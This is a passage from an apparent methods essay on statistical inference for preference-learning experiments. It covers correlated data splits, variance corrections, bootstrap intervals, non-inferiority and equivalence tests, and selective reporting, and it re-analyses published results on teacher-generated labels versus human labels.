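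The overlap matters when the conclusion is about newly collected data. Every redraw then shares whatever is unusual about the pool, so the results are correlated. The earlier formula for the average of correlated runs therefore applies, now with $J$ redraws that each have variance $V$ and a correlation $r$ between any two. Their sample variance $S^2$ is also too small, on average only $(1-r)V$, as *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) notes. Combining the two gives

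$$\text{Var}(\bar{D}) = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{r}{1-r}\right) \mathbb{E}[S^2]$$

The usual formula has only the $1/J$ term. Correlation between the results makes its variance estimate too small, because correlated results lie closer together and their mean has an error that doesn't average out.

The best-known correction comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. It applies to experiments that repeatedly divide one dataset at random into training and test data, and estimates the variance of the mean as

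$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) S^2$$

This amounts to setting $r$ to the share of the data used for testing. With five repeats and a 90/10 split, the factor is $1/5 + 1/9 = 0.311$ instead of 0.2, which makes the standard error $\sqrt{0.311/0.2} \approx 1.25$ times as large.

The correction has more effect as the number of repeats grows. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a case with 50 repeats, a 90/10 split, an average difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The usual standard error is 0.00566, which gives a p-value of 0.000055. The corrected standard error is 0.01448, which raises the p-value to 0.091. Without the correction, researchers could make almost any small difference significant by splitting the same data enough times.

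The formula is easy to misapply. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) multiplies the usual standard error by $\sqrt{1 + n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}}$, but the correct multiplier is $\sqrt{1 + J\,n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}}$. With that paper's $J = 10$ splits and 25% test share, the printed formula widens the interval by a factor of 1.15 instead of 2.08.

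### Why the correction doesn't fit a fixed test set

Nadeau and Bengio's correction was made for experiments in which each repeat redraws both the training and the test data. It uses the ratio $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ to roughly approximate the resulting correlation between repeats. A preference experiment keeps the same test set and redraws which pairs are labelled, so the ratio does not describe how its repeats are related.

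The ratio could be computed in two ways from Afzali and colleagues' data, but neither is justified. Dividing the 3,805 test prompts by the roughly 21,000 labelled pairs gives 0.18. A test set twice as large would double this ratio and widen the interval, even though extra prompts make the scores more precise and don't affect the overlap between labelled sets. Treating the unlabelled 70% as the test data gives a ratio of 2.33 and, with five splits, a standard error 3.6 times as large as the usual one.

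*Beyond Differences* (2026) adapts the correction more carefully, in a study of methods for estimating treatment effects. It measures the overlap of the test sets and of the training sets separately, and weights each by its share of the variance. The choice of test data typically caused 88% of the variance between repeats on one of its two measures and 70% on the other, so the number of evaluation examples limited the precision more than the number of repeats did. The equivalent for a fixed test set is to estimate the test-sampling noise from the prompts, as above, and consider the overlap of the training pairs separately.

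The correction is approximate even in the setting it was designed for. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* studies a test that leaves out one part of the data at a time. For this test, the correction can overstate the variance, while the uncorrected t-test understates it whenever the correlation is positive. According to the paper, no adjustment to the variance helps if the results are not normally distributed.

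### What one pool can show about another

In general, it is impossible to estimate the correlation from the repeats themselves. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved a closely related result for K-fold cross-validation, which divides a dataset into $K$ parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, they showed that no estimator of the variance of the average error is unbiased for every distribution of the data, and that estimators that ignore the overlap can grossly underestimate the variance.

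The difficulty comes from not knowing the true average error, $\mu$. Suppose there are $N$ examples in parts of size $m$. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of one example's error, $\omega$ for the covariance of two errors in the same part and $\gamma$ for the covariance of two errors in different parts. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{N}\omega + \frac{N-m}{N}\gamma$$

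A variance estimator combines squares and products of the observed errors. Their expected values are $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, $\omega + \mu^2$ and $\gamma + \mu^2$, depending on which errors are multiplied. To match the formula for all values of $\sigma^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$, the estimator must weight them by $1/N$, $(m-1)/N$ and $(N-m)/N$. These weights add up to 1, so the estimator's expected value always includes an unwanted $\mu^2$. Intuitively, when all the errors are high, one dataset can't show whether the method is poor or chance raised the errors together.

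Redraws from one pool have the same problem. If the teacher's labels do better on every redraw, the method may be better, or the pool may happen to suit it. Researchers can only assume a correlation between redraws and see how the interval changes. One way to choose values is to suppose that each labelled pair makes its own small contribution to the result and that these contributions add up. The correlation between two redraws would then equal the fraction of labelled pairs they share, which is 0.3 when 30% of the pool is labelled. For contributions from the unlabelled pairs it would be 0.7, though much of their effect cancels in the paired difference. These values are only a guide, because real training isn't additive and independent training seeds would lower the correlation. They give the following intervals for the worked example.

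| Assumed correlation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (this pool only) | 0.82 | −0.96 to 3.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −1.5 to 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.45 | −2.7 to 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.90 | −6.8 to 9.4 |

Drawing more splits would not solve the problem. With 100 splits and the same variance, the usual standard error would fall to 0.18, but with a correlation of 0.3 the true standard error would still be about 1.2. The overlap matters much less when the labelled share is tiny. Lee and colleagues labelled 1% of their pool. Under the same simple model, the correlation from the labelled pairs would be about 0.01, and with five splits the usual standard error would be only 2.5% too small.

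Even the wider intervals apply only if the new pool comes from the same source, with the same kind of annotators, instructions and responses. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies Nadeau and Bengio's correction to medical data, therefore describes its intervals as covering uncertainty within each dataset.

Disjoint labelled blocks aren't independent samples from the pool, because a pair in one block can't be in another. In the additive model, the average over equal blocks that cover the whole pool would be exactly the same however the pool was divided. The usual standard error would still be above zero, so it would be too large for a conclusion about this pool. For a conclusion about new pools, blocks remain the better design as far as the teacher's data are concerned.

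### Bootstrapping the splits

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. With $n$ splits, researchers draw $n$ results at random, allowing repeats, and average them. They do this thousands of times and use the range containing the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The method needs no formula for the standard error, which makes it useful for statistics such as the median, and the interval doesn't have to be symmetric.

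The resampling has to draw whole splits, each with all its seeds. Drawing individual runs from the ten in the worked example would treat them as independent again. The clinical study likewise resamples whole patients instead of single recordings.

With few splits, however, the bootstrap gives intervals that are much too narrow. For the worked example, the exact 95% interval, calculated from all 3,125 ordered resamples of the five results, runs from −0.1 to 2.7, which is about 60% as wide as the t interval. The resampled averages vary less than they should because they vary around the observed mean instead of the unknown true one, and the procedure does not allow for how poorly five results determine the standard deviation. If the differences are normally distributed, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true average roughly 85% of the time with five splits and 75% with three. With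 30 splits, the bootstrap interval is only about 6% narrower than the t interval.

Neither the bootstrap nor the t interval can reveal a rare training collapse that didn't occur on any of the splits. For fewer than about 20 splits, the t interval is the better default, with the individual differences printed next to it so that readers can see any outlier.

Many papers also bootstrap the test prompts. Resampling 3,805 prompts for one pair of trained students gives a precise estimate of test-sampling noise, but it doesn't measure variation between splits, because both students stay the same. *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (2022) makes this point about tests in language processing. The bootstrapped differences describe particular trained models, and their distribution is not that of the learning method's expected performance over different training sets. A bootstrap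 over prompts can therefore produce a narrow interval from a single split even when another split would give a different answer, and adding prompts or resamples would not fix this. For a simple average, Miller considers this kind of bootstrap unnecessary, since the formula gives the same standard error with less work.

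## Deciding whether the conclusion holds

Whether an interval for the average difference supports a conclusion depends on the exact claim. Tao and Li write that a small teacher's labels can "match or even exceed" human ones, which is two claims. To show that one arm exceeds the other, researchers have to rule out a difference of zero, and to show that the arms match, they have to rule out every difference large enough to matter. If they claim that a method ranks first, they have to show that it beats every rival.

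Without a stated criterion, authors can describe similar gaps in different ways. Tao and Li say that the teacher's labels outperformed human ones, based on a gap of 0.21 points of gold reward. They also trained the OPT-1.3B student with teachers of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. It scored 4.84, 4.78 and 4.91 respectively, which they call "nearly comparable". They therefore treat a gap of 0.13 as a tie and one of 0.21 as a win, but don't say where the boundary lies or why.

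### Testing whether one arm exceeds the other

A claim that one result exceeds another holds if the whole 95% interval for the average paired difference is above zero. In the five-split example, the teacher's labels averaged 1.3 GRA points higher, but the interval includes zero, so the claim does not hold (p = 0.19).

In Tao and Li's five redraws of the data split, the teacher's labels led by 0.14 points on average. This lead is harder to judge without the variance of the paired difference. Given the variances of the separate arms, it would be significant, and would therefore establish "exceeds", only if the two arms' scores had a correlation above about 0.95 across the splits.

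### Testing whether the arms match

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equal, because a small experiment can miss a large difference. Researchers could make almost any two methods appear to match by running only two splits.

Tao and Li conclude that teacher labels work about as well as human ones, partly because GPT-4 preferred the teacher-label student's responses close to 50% of the time. They tested five students on 100 prompts each. If GPT-4 chose a winner every time, a result of 50% on 100 prompts would be consistent with a true win rate from about 40% to 60%. Similar results for five students make a large difference less likely, but a 10-point disadvantage for any one of them could easily go unnoticed.

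A non-inferiority test shows that one arm is not worse than the other by more than a chosen margin $\delta$. It assumes that the arm is worse by at least $\delta$ and checks whether the results rule this out. At the usual 5% level, the claim holds if

$$\bar{D} - t \times \text{SE} > -\delta$$

where $t$ leaves 5% of the t distribution above it, which is 2.13 for five splits. The left side is also the lower end of the 90% interval, since that interval leaves 5% on each side.

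An equivalence test also has to rule out a difference of $\delta$ or more in the other direction. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, both of which must succeed, so the whole 90% interval has to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Running two tests requires no correction, because the true difference can't be below $-\delta$ and above $\delta$ at the same time.

With a margin of 2 points, the five-split example gives the following results.

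| Claim | Requirement | Result | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher labels exceed human labels | 95% interval above 0 | −0.96 to 3.56 | No |
| Teacher labels are not worse by more than 2 points | Lower end of 90% interval above −2 | −0.44 | Yes |
| The two are equivalent within 2 points | 90% interval between −2 and 2 | −0.44 to 3.04 | No |

The equivalence test fails only because the teacher's labels might be more than 2 points better. A team that wants to replace human labels to save money wouldn't mind that, so non-inferiority is usually the right test for it. Equivalence tests suit claims that a choice makes no difference, such as that the teacher's size hardly matters.

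The non-inferiority result is fairly robust. Adding the 0.5 points of test-sampling noise assumed earlier moves the lower end of the interval to −0.74. The result also holds for newly collected data if the correlation between redraws is 0.3, which puts the lower end at −1.8, but it fails if the correlation is above about 0.34.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick 0.5 points here and claim non-inferiority, or 3.1 points and claim equivalence. The margin should be the largest loss they would accept in exchange for fewer human labels, which is partly a practical judgement.

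Experiments with deliberately poor labels can show when a margin is too wide. In Tao and Li's experiments, the student trained only on pairs where the teacher contradicted the annotators scored 4.01, 0.62 below the student trained with human labels. With a margin of 0.7, labels that always contradict the annotators would count as good enough. That student also had fewer training pairs, but a sensible margin on this metric would still be well below 0.62.

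A narrow margin requires more splits. With the spread in the example, five splits could establish equivalence within 2 points only if the average difference was within about 0.26 points of zero. If researchers planned a non-inferiority test and it succeeds, they can also test for "exceeds" without correcting for multiple tests. If they planned only to test for "exceeds" and it fails, they shouldn't choose a margin afterward so that they can claim "not worse".

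### How often one method beats the other

A team that collects one labelled set and trains one student may care more about its chance of getting a better model than about the average difference. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose judging methods by the probability that method A scores higher than method B on a fresh run, with a new split and new seeds. The estimate is the share of paired runs that A wins:

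$$\hat{P}(A > B) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[Y_{A,i} > Y_{B,i}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if A wins run $i$ and 0 otherwise.

The recommended threshold is 0.75 because it separated ordinary fluctuations from published improvements well across the five tasks studied. The threshold is therefore a convention based on past results. None of the five tasks involved preference learning, so a team could reasonably choose another value in advance.

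Bouthillier and colleagues accept a method as better if the 95% bootstrap interval for the probability that it outperforms the other method has a lower end above 0.5 and an upper end above 0.75. The second condition requires only that 0.75 remain plausible, so a method with an estimate of 0.68 and an interval from 0.55 to 0.80 would pass.

In the five-split example, the teacher's labels won seven of the ten runs, which gives an estimate of 70%. Resampling whole splits gives an interval from 30% to 100%, so the first condition fails. If we instead assume the differences are normally distributed, their average of 1.3 and single-run standard deviation of 1.89 give an estimate of 75%. Five splits are too few to tell whether the true probability is above the threshold.

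Bouthillier and colleagues tested their rule in simulations. Comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Their rule, with 50 runs per method, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. Comparing averages over 50 runs missed about 90% of meaningful improvements because the researchers required a lead of about two standard deviations, in line with typical published improvements. If the methods' scores are independent and normally distributed, a method with that lead scores higher in 92% of runs. This threshold stays fixed as runs are added, whereas the lead that a t-test requires shrinks, so these results aren't a reason to avoid t-tests.

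The probability of winning and a test on the average can disagree. Suppose that 100 splits give an average lead of 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. The lead is significant, at 2.6 standard errors above zero, but the better method wins only about 60% of runs. Or suppose that a method wins by 1 point on 90% of splits but loses by 20 points on the rest because training collapses. Its average is then 1.1 points lower than the other method's. A team might still prefer this method if it can detect a collapse and retrain, but probably should not if it has to use whatever model it gets. Researchers should report both measures and decide beforehand which one the claim depends on.

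### Ranking several methods

If a paper claims that one method is the best of several, the ranking should be reasonably stable across splits. Counting how often each method ranks first is a useful summary, but a method can look consistently best by chance. If five equally good methods are compared on five independent splits, there is a 29% chance that one of them will rank first on at least three.

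Testing every pair of methods also raises the chance of a false positive. Five methods make ten pairs, and if the ten tests were independent and all the methods equally good, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.5%. With five splits, a difference then has to exceed 5.6 standard errors instead of 2.8. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

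Researchers who name their candidate in advance can avoid this correction. They can claim that it ranks first if it beats each rival in a separate test at the 5% level. If they choose the candidate by looking at the results, a simple safeguard is to choose it on some splits and test it on new ones.

Bouthillier and colleagues note that corrections for multiple comparisons become very strict as the number of methods grows, and that the winner of a competition with hundreds of entries is partly arbitrary. They recommend highlighting every method that is statistically indistinguishable from the best. A small number of splits often can't support a stronger conclusion.

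Combining results from several datasets raises a similar problem. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is often recommended for this. It ranks the differences by size and treats each dataset as one observation. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets, which gives the test very little power. With three datasets, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25, and it takes at least six to get below 0.05. Requiring an improvement on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests, works better when there are few datasets. But each dataset then needs its own test, and for a claim about splits, that test requires repeated splits of the dataset.

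### Does agreement across many settings replace repeated splits?

Researchers who run each experiment once can still argue that a result is reliable because it appears in many settings. Afzali and colleagues have this kind of evidence. Their main comparison covers three datasets (HH-RLHF, TL;DR and UltraFeedback), two teacher-student pairs, and three training losses. The losses are DPO and two variants: IPO, which is meant to reduce overfitting, and rDPO, which is meant to tolerate wrong labels. Confidence-weighted teacher labels beat human labels (or GPT-4's, for UltraFeedback) in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

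This agreement is real evidence because each comparison uses newly trained students, so a lucky training run could explain one win but not 17. If the arms were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the weighted labels would win at least 17 of 18 only about once in 14,000 experiments.

However, the comparisons are probably not independent. If each dataset was split only once, the 18 comparisons use only three splits, with six comparisons on each. The teachers may be shared too, because a teacher's training doesn't depend on the student's loss. A labelled set that happened to produce a good teacher could then help the weighted labels under all three losses.

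Suppose, as in the planning example, that the split contributes a variance of 3.0 to each paired difference and everything else contributes 0.5. If each dataset has only one split and the arms do not truly differ, the weighted labels would still win at least 17 of 18 comparisons in about one of every 18 experiments.

Afzali and colleagues don't make clear how many splits they used. They say that they split the training data at random in all experiments, and that the student's alignment data is "fixed across all experiments" in the main comparison. This could mean that each dataset had one split, or only that the arms in each comparison shared one. On HH-RLHF, the human-label students score 56.9% and 78.8%, and they have the same two scores in a later experiment that uses different teachers. Students retrained on a new split would be unlikely to get exactly the same scores, so both experiments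 probably used the same split of HH-RLHF.

The code could show whether the runs shared one split, but in September 2026 Afzali and colleagues' project page still said that it "will be released soon". Anyone checking such an experiment can look for the line that draws the split and see whether the runs reuse a fixed seed or a saved list of pairs. If neither the paper nor the code shows this, the authors may know. Otherwise, the cautious assumption is that each dataset was split only once.

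On that assumption, the dataset should be the unit of analysis. The weighted labels led by an average of 4.5 points on HH-RLHF, 2.4 on TL;DR and 3.0 on UltraFeedback. Treating these as three results gives an average lead of 3.3 points with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 6.0. Treating all 18 comparisons as independent would give a narrower interval, from 2.3 to 4.3.

Testing on more datasets helps because each one is split separately. Afzali and colleagues also tested four Reddit communities, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, each with a 7-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter student. The weighted teacher labels beat the human labels in all eight comparisons. With these communities included, the weighted labels have a positive average lead on each of the seven datasets and an overall lead of 3.0 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.0. This is good evidence that weighted teacher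 labels do better on average across datasets like these, even though each dataset was split only once.

It doesn't show how much the result on any one dataset depends on its split. It also doesn't support the claim that using 20% of the annotations works better than using all of them, since that comparison used a different split ratio and the margin was only 0.6 points. New losses and judges add less evidence than new datasets do. When GPT-4 judged the same 18 comparisons, the weighted labels had the higher win rate in 16, but it was presumably judging the same students.

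The agreement also disappears without the weights. Unweighted teacher labels beat human labels in 10 of the 18 comparisons, with an average difference of −0.1 points. With the dataset as the unit of analysis, the 90% interval for this difference runs from −3.1 to 2.9 points, so the results don't establish equivalence within 2 points. On TL;DR, unweighted teacher labels do 2.1 points worse than human labels.

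Tao and Li's main comparisons are more consistent for unweighted labels. The teacher's labels won with all seven students on HH-RLHF, including some from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, and with all four on TL;DR. But those 11 wins come from only two datasets, and if each dataset had one split, the two splits could favour the same arm by chance half the time.

### When selection produces the result

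All these tests assume that researchers report what they planned to report. Selecting which results to report can make one of two equally good arms look better, and the usual interval doesn't account for this selection.

The simplest form of selective reporting is to report only the best seed. If two arms are equally good and the paired difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the most favourable of five splits will show a lead of 2.2 points on average. Reporting every planned split prevents this. Choosing a seed with a tuning set and then testing on separate prompts also prevents it, provided that both arms get the same number of tries.

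Tuning one arm more than the other has a similar effect. With four equally good settings, the best score will be about one standard deviation above the average by chance. Afzali and colleagues compared four formulas for turning the teacher's score gap into a weight, and used the one that scored highest. With this formula, the Qwen2.5-7B student reached 75.2% on HH-RLHF, above the 72.7% of the student trained on all the human labels. With the other three, it reached 70.1%, 69.2% and 72.5%, all below 72.7%.

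This doesn't prove that chance decided the result. The chosen formula also scored best on the harmless and helpful data, there is a good reason to give tied pairs no weight, and Afzali and colleagues present the comparison as support for their design. But they don't say whether they chose the formula before seeing these scores. Fixing the formula and testing it on new splits would remove any advantage from a lucky split or training run, though removing any advantage from the particular test prompts would also require new prompts.

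A third form of selection is adding splits until the difference becomes significant. If the arms are equal and the variance is known, testing five times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%, and testing ten times raises it to about 19%. Researchers who don't want to fix the number of splits beforehand can plan the interim tests and use a stricter significance level for each. With five equally spaced tests, a level of about 1.6% per test keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

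### When the sign changes between splits

The teacher's labels can lose on some splits without refuting a claim about the average. Even a method that wins 75% of the time, Bouthillier and colleagues' threshold, would lose at least one of five independent splits in about 76% of experiments. Conversely, five wins out of five are not quite significant if researchers count only wins and losses, because all five splits would favor the same arm 6% of the time even if the arms were equally good.

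It helps to check whether the split causes the change. In the example, the teacher's labels won with both seeds on splits 1, 3 and 4 and lost with both on split 5, while the seeds disagreed on split 2. The estimated standard deviation is about 1.75 points between splits and 0.7 between seeds, so the labelled pairs probably affect which arm wins. If the seeds disagreed just as often on every split, training noise would be the more likely explanation.

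Researchers may want to compare the winning and losing splits, for example by counting the harmless pairs in each labelled set. But with five splits they will almost certainly find some difference, so they need to test any explanation on new splits.

The conclusion should follow the planned test. If the 95% interval is above zero, the method is better on average, though a team using it once may not benefit if the result reverses on some splits. If the interval includes zero but the non-inferiority test succeeds, the researchers can claim only that the method isn't worse by more than the margin. If neither test succeeds, the result is inconclusive, and calling it a tie would require an equivalence test.

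In the example, researchers can say that the teacher's labels are at most 2 points worse on average across splits of this pool, but they can't guarantee this for every labelled set. If the estimates are accurate, the teacher's labels would be more than 2 points worse in about 4% of single runs, and five splits are too few to rule out a much higher share.

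## What published experiments repeated, and what to report

Readers can apply these tests to a published result only if they know what its authors repeated. The "±" after a score doesn't show this, because its meaning varies. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, use it for the standard deviation over three training seeds. Afzali and colleagues use it for the spread of one trained student's scores across three groups of test prompts and, in the bottom row of the same table, for the spread between three datasets. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, draw error bars that mix variation across evaluation batches with variation across runs.

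| Study | What changed between repeats | Repeats | Result | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li, new splits | Labelled and unlabelled pairs | 5 | Gold reward 4.81 (teacher labels) and 4.67 (human labels), "variances" 0.12 and 0.14 | Larger students, other split ratios |
| Tao and Li, other judges | Gold reward model | 2 | Teacher labels ahead in 7 of 8 comparisons | New splits, new training |
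| Afzali and colleagues, single datasets | Test prompts | 3 | For example, GRA 60.79 ± 2.98 (weighted teacher labels) and 56.88 ± 4.43 (human labels) | New splits, new training |
| Afzali and colleagues, average row | Dataset | 3 | For example, 59.4 ± 4.10 and 58.9 ± 2.29 | How the score on any one dataset would vary |
| Cho and colleagues | Training seed | 3 | Win rate 34.51 ± 0.72 (new method) and 31.44 ± 1.37 (older method) | Other preference data |
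| Oh and colleagues | Training seed | 3 | For example, win rate 85.1 ± 1.2 (random pairs) and 66.4 ± 1.0 (selected pairs) | Another sample of prompts |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Evaluation batches and runs together | Not given with the plot | Error bars on win-rate curves | How much each source contributes |
| Xu and colleagues | Seeds that apparently also changed the data | 5 | Standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.6 points for a model with no further training | How much of the spread comes from training |

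Of the checks in the table, only Tao and Li's redraws clearly test whether the result depends on which pairs have human labels.

### One trained student, three groups of prompts

Afzali and colleagues present their "±" values as evidence of robustness, but these values measure only variation across test prompts. On HH-RLHF with the DPO loss, the OPT-13B student scored 60.79 ± 2.98 with confidence-weighted teacher labels, 55.01 ± 3.58 with plain teacher labels and 56.88 ± 4.43 with human labels.

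Dividing each standard deviation by $\sqrt{3}$ gives standard errors of 1.72, 2.07 and 2.56 points. If we treat the students' scores as independent, we get these differences:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted teacher labels minus human labels | 3.91 | 3.08 | −4.6 to 12.5 |
| Weighted minus plain teacher labels | 5.78 | 2.69 | −1.7 to 13.2 |
| Plain teacher labels minus human labels | −1.87 | 3.29 | −11.0 to 7.3 |

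The intervals use a multiplier of 2.78 because two standard deviations, each computed from three scores, give four degrees of freedom. All three intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish any of the differences, even for these particular students.

The intervals may be too wide, since the students presumably answered the same prompts. A paired analysis would use only three differences, so its multiplier would be 4.30. The lead over plain teacher labels would then be significant if the two students' scores correlated above about 0.76 across the three groups. The lead over human labels would need a correlation of about 0.99. Readers could check both if the paper listed each student's three scores.

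Three scores are also too few for a reliable standard deviation. On TL;DR with the rDPO loss, the OPT-13B student has a standard deviation of 0.28 with human labels and 4.80 with weighted teacher labels. The noise from the prompts should be about the same for both, because their scores are similar (55% and 62%). The table has 54 standard deviations, each from three numbers, so we would expect some to be very small and others very large by chance. Calculating the noise from the individual prompts would avoid this problem.

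The bottom row uses a different calculation. Its entry for human labels with the OPT-13B student and DPO is 58.9 ± 2.29, where 58.9 is the mean of the scores on the three datasets (56.88, 57.79 and 62.12) and 2.29 is their standard deviation when the sum of squared deviations is divided by three instead of two. The other averages follow the same pattern. If the standard deviations for single datasets also use this formula, the standard errors above should be about 22% larger.

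The spread between datasets can give a misleading impression of precision. Weighted teacher labels with rDPO average 63.0 ± 0.75, although the standard deviations on the three datasets are 1.96, 4.80 and 2.33. The spread is small only because the student scored 62% to 64% on all three. With Qwen2.5-14B and IPO, the weighted labels average 77.1 ± 9.93, because the student scored 87% on HH-RLHF and 64% on TL;DR. Neither spread indicates how precisely the paper measured the difference between two arms.

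The scores in this appendix also differ from the main results, although Afzali and colleagues say that the set-up is the same. On TL;DR, the OPT-13B student with weighted labels and DPO scores 56.6% in the main comparison, 0.4 points below human labels, but 53.85% here, 3.9 points below. Weighted labels beat human labels in 16 of 18 comparisons here, compared with 17 of 18 in the main results. If the three groups were equal in size and covered the whole test set, their average would match the main score for the same responses. The groups may therefore leave out some prompts, or the students may have generated new responses.

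In the same appendix, Afzali and colleagues also compared two Qwen2.5-7B students, one trained on human labels and one on weighted labels. For each prompt, they subtracted the human-label student's gold reward from the weighted-label student's. The weighted-label student scored higher on more than half the prompts in each of four datasets, but the comparison still covers only one trained pair per dataset.

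They did repeat one experiment, the test of poisoned labels. They ran each poisoned condition with three seeds and plotted how often the teacher disagreed with people. This is useful evidence about the teacher, but the paper gives only a single GRA for the student at each level of poisoning, with no spread, so it doesn't show how much the final result varied.

### The same student with two different scores

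Afzali and colleagues report two results for Tao and Li's original combination of an OPT-125M teacher, an OPT-1.3B student and HH-RLHF. In their comparison of student sizes, human labels do 4.8 points better than the teacher's. In their test of whether to keep only the teacher's most confident labels, the baseline that keeps all the teacher's labels does 1.5 points better than human labels. A reader could cite the same paper for or against the claim that a small teacher's labels match human ones.

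| Student and labels | Comparison of student sizes | Filtering experiment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, human | 71.5 | 64.4 | −7.1 |
| OPT-1.3B, plain teacher | 66.7 | 65.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, human | 71.1 | 61.8 | −9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain teacher | 72.0 | 63.2 | −8.8 |

The set-ups differ at least in how the teacher is trained. According to the text, the comparison of student sizes uses DPO, as in Tao and Li's method, while the filtering experiment uses the Bradley-Terry loss. This difference could affect only the students trained on teacher labels.

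The OPT-1.3B student with human labels dropped by 7.1 points, which is unexplained, like the Qwen2.5-7B student's drop discussed earlier. The drop would be nearly three standard errors even with only 660 test prompts. The starting model, the unlabelled pairs or the training settings may have changed along with the seed, but the paper doesn't report whether they did, so the drop isn't an estimate of seed variance.

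Comparing the two arms doesn't reliably cancel the unknown change either. Both Qwen2.5-7B students dropped by about 9 points, so the difference between them hardly changed. For OPT-1.3B, the drop was mainly in the human-label student, and the ranking of the two students reversed.

Afzali and colleagues claim that weighting all the teacher's labels works better than keeping only the confident ones. They report that OPT-1.3B scores 69.9% with weighting and 67.7% with only the top 30% of labels. The 69.9% matches the score in their comparison of student sizes, and the 67.7% matches their filtering experiment, so they appear to be comparing two sets of runs whose human-label scores differ by more than the claimed improvement.

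The results differ when each method is compared with the human-label student from its own set of runs. For OPT-1.3B, filtering is 3.3 points better than human labels and weighting is 1.6 points worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, filtering is 9.5 points better and weighting is 4.1 points better. This doesn't prove that filtering is better than weighting, because the human-label scores are unstable. A fair test would train both kinds of student on the same splits with the same settings.

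The plain teacher labels may also be a weaker baseline than Tao and Li's original method. On HH-RLHF, an OPT-125M teacher trained with fine-tuning and DPO agreed with people on only 52.1% of pairs, compared with 63.8% for the Bradley-Terry teacher and 60.6% for Tao and Li's own teacher. Tao and Li labelled more pairs, but the labelling method may differ too. Afzali and colleagues' main text describes comparing the two responses' probabilities directly, whereas their appendix uses the implicit reward, as Tao and Li do. If their code follows the main text, the teacher would tend to favour shorter responses, because each added word lowers a response's probability.

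One pair of scores may come from the wrong student. In the experiment where the teacher labels responses generated during training, the paper compares the result with ordinary CW-DPO for Qwen2.5-3B, which it lists as 61.3% on HH-RLHF and 56.6% on TL;DR. In the main comparison, these are exactly the OPT-13B student's scores, while the Qwen2.5-3B student scored 73.3% and 62.7%. If the listed scores are a copying error, the drop on HH-RLHF was 18.2 points, not 6.2. Printing each run's identifier beside its scores in the supplementary files would make such mistakes easier to find.

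### What Tao and Li's checks cover

From their five redraws of the split, Tao and Li conclude that their findings are "statistically stable under different dataset splits".

The published figures don't support such a strong conclusion, because they show that the teacher's labels scored higher on average, but not on how many splits. If the two arms' scores varied independently with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, human labels would score higher on about 39% of splits. If the scores rose and fell together, the teacher's labels could have scored higher on all five.

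The values 0.12 and 0.14 may also be standard deviations, because authors sometimes use "variance" for any measure of spread. Afzali and colleagues, for example, give standard deviations under the heading "Results variance". If Tao and Li did the same, the lead of 0.14 would be significant with a correlation between the arms above about 0.63, instead of 0.95, and human labels would win on about 22% of splits if the arms were independent. The ten individual scores would resolve the ambiguity.

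The other checks in the appendix don't redraw the split. Besides changing the judge, Tao and Li varied the teacher and the training:

| Change | Student | Teacher labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M as teacher | Mistral-7B | 7.27 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M as teacher | Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Pythia-160M as teacher | Mistral-7B | 8.01 | 7.19 |
| Teacher trained as an ordinary reward model | OPT-1.3B | 4.86 | 4.63 |
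| Student trained without SFT | OPT-1.3B | 3.83 | 3.77 |

The teacher's labels lead in every row, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on one teacher or one training method. But the three Mistral-7B rows share a single human-label score, so an unlucky training run for that student would make all three teachers look better. Without SFT, the lead is only 0.06 points, so much of the usual lead may arise in the fine-tuning stage.

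The teacher's labels also led at all five values of $\beta$ that they tried, by 0.21 to 0.47 points. All five leads exceed the average lead of 0.14 points over the five new splits. If all five were measured on the original split, that split may have favoured the teacher somewhat. However, four of them come from values of $\beta$ that weren't used on the new splits, so $\beta$ may also explain some of the difference. Repeating the whole $\beta$ sweep on one new split would help to separate the effect of the split from that of $\beta$.

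### New training runs on the same data

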